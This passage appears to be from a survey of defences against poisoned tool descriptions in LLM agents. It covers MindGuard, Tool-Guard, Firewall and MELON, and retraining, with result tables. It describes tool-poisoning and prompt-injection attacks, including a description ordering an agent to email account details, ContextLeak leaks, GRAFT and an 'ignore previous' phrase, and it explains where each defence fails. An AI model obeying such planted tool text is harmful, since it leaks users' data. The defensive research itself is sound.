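| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting an instruction in a reference document | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Judging by its name, the last category is closest to the attractive currency tool. It was the only one of the study's 12 categories in which neither source of evidence by itself reached an AUC of 0.75, and it contained just 29 malicious sessions.

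King and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors can't detect an attack that only changes the content a tool returns. For example, a currency tool that returns yesterday's rate makes the same kinds of requests as one that returns today's. The log also covers only programs inside the container, so it can't record what a remote server does with the text it receives. Because the classifier judged completed sessions, it would have alerted the user only after the harm was done.

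How recorded sessions are classified matters as much as the recording itself. Falco, a widely used monitor with ready-made rules for servers, flagged every session in the collection, benign or malicious, because its rules reacted to the agent software's normal behaviour.

### Reading the agent model's attention

A poisoned description can make an agent misuse another tool, as when Invariant Labs' adding tool redirected email. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, look for this influence inside the agent's model. When the model proposes a tool call, MindGuard measures how strongly the call's tokens attend to the user's request and to each tool's description. It first discards tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, then adds up the squared attention weights for each part of the text. For each tool that the agent is not calling, it computes

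ratio = attention to that tool's description / (attention to the user's request + attention to the called tool's description)

A high ratio means that a tool not involved in the call has influenced it. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and identifies that tool as the source. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the agent's model. The false-positive rates are for calls that the attack did not influence, both with and without a poisoned description in the context.

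| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate, poisoned description present | False-positive rate, no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The 91.2% is 62 of only 68 poisoned calls, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 97%. The check took less than a second and needed no extra model queries. When MindGuard correctly flagged a call, it identified the right tool 98.6% of the time on average across seven model configurations.

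MindGuard needs the attention weights from when the model writes the tool call. Companies that run their own models and anyone who runs an open model have these weights, but developers who use a commercial model through its public interface do not.

MindGuard also ignores calls to the poisoned tool itself by design. Wang and colleagues assume that other safeguards deny untrusted servers dangerous permissions. MindGuard therefore doesn't cover most of the attacks without an overt command discussed so far. GRAFT, ContextLeak and the currency tool all work by getting the agent to call the tool whose description is misleading, and a called tool's description is supposed to influence the call. MindGuard does address attacks that Li and colleagues call "implicit", in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

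### Planning without the suspect description

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, address the same kind of influence without access to the model's internals. Their system, Tool-Guard, sorts tools into two lists. At first, every tool is on the main list, and the list of possibly influenced tools is empty. Each step then works as follows:

1. The agent's model plans its next action twice, each time reading the descriptions from only one list. It can also answer that no tool on that list is suitable.
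2. Tool-Guard picks one of the proposed calls. A language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether its inputs come from the request or from earlier results.
3. If the call passes both checks, it runs. If not, Tool-Guard moves the called tool to the influenced list and the model plans again.

Suppose a backup tool's description contains an instruction for the agent to email account details to a stranger. The proposed email fails the checks, so the email tool moves to the influenced list. From then on, the model plans any use of email without reading the backup tool's description. Both tools remain available for legitimate tasks.

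On AgentDojo, with about 40% of the tools poisoned and GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, attacks without a defence in place succeeded in 10.3% of tasks. With Tool-Guard, they succeeded in 0.8%, averaged over five runs. The success rates with Tool-Guard were 1.5% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Tool-Guard's checks did nearly all of the blocking. In a test with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 2.1% of tasks both with the full system and with the checks alone. But the agent completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks with the checks alone, compared with 72.2% with the full system, so planning with separate lists mainly lets the agent finish its work after a check rejects a call. The full system used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

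In the main tests, the researchers appended explicit orders to honest descriptions, so the results don't measure protection against false claims. But the design suggests which attacks without a command it might stop. Neither check uses the tool descriptions, so both should treat a private key's location as unfounded if it appears only in a description, even one that presents it as normal. An honest tool that requires a fixed folder could fail for the same reason. ContextLeak's calls might pass the check on inputs, since the text they send comes from the user. The currency call would pass both checks.

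### Checking the data before it leaves

To stop attacks like ContextLeak, Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent check a tool's inputs for sensitive context before sending them. They warn that a strict filter would disrupt honest tools that need this context. Removing the conversation from every call would stop a malicious support-ticket tool but also make an honest one useless, and exempting support tools would let the malicious one through. Jia and colleagues did not test such a filter and leave the question to future work.

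Dai and colleagues tested Firewall, the defence that removes unjustified inputs before a call. They also combined it with text detectors, repetition of the user's request, and MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of that request. If the agent still makes the same call, something other than the user's request probably caused it. The table shows attack success rates on MCPTox.

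| Defence | Order after an "ignore previous" phrase | Order refined by AttackMove | Harmful value presented as normal (GRAFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 81.3% | 88.0% |
| Firewall | 13.1% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| All four combined | 0.0% | 25.3% | 50.7% |

The combination blocked all of the familiar orders, but GRAFT still succeeded in about half of the tasks. MELON alone reduced GRAFT's success rate only to 81.3%. A planted order can trigger a call whatever the user asked for, so it shows up in MELON's second run, which uses a neutral task. GRAFT's harmful value appears only when the agent has a real reason to use the tool, and the neutral task doesn't provide one.

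### Retraining the agent's model

Retraining can change how much a model trusts a description, though it gives the defender no new evidence. Jia and colleagues tested ContextLeak on three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had retrained to resist prompt injection. GPT-4o rated the quality of the inputs each model wrote from 1 to 10.

| Model | Malicious tool chosen: prompt / history / tool list | Correct tool chosen, no attack | Input quality, no attack |
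|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% / 67% / 34% | 18% | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 8% / 6% / 9% | 15% | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 10% / 6% / 9% | 17% | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 42% / 68% / 33% | 17% | 3.30 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that StruQ and SecAlign resisted the attack mainly because retraining had made them worse at using tools. The drop in input quality supports this. But SecAlign chose the correct tool almost as often as the original model and the malicious one far less often, so general weakness may not explain all of their resistance. The original model found the correct tool in only 18% of ordinary tasks, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about capable agents.

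Dai and colleagues retrained a much more capable model, Qwen3.8-27B, against GRAFT. The training cut GRAFT's success rate from 84.4% to 37.8%. It also helped against attacks it hadn't included, cutting AttackMove's success rate from 68.9% to 28.9%.

Correct tool selection also fell, from 93.3% to 78.0%. This drop seems specific to tool use, because the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 85%, so a developer who looked only at general benchmarks would have missed it.

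Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how common and how costly attacks are. Retraining prevented about 47 successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks and caused about 15 additional wrong tool choices per 100 ordinary ones. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as a wrong choice, retraining pays off when

attacked tasks / ordinary tasks > 15.3 / (46.6 × k)

If both are equally harmful, about a quarter of all tasks would have to be under attack. If an attack is 100 times as harmful, about one task in 300 would be enough.
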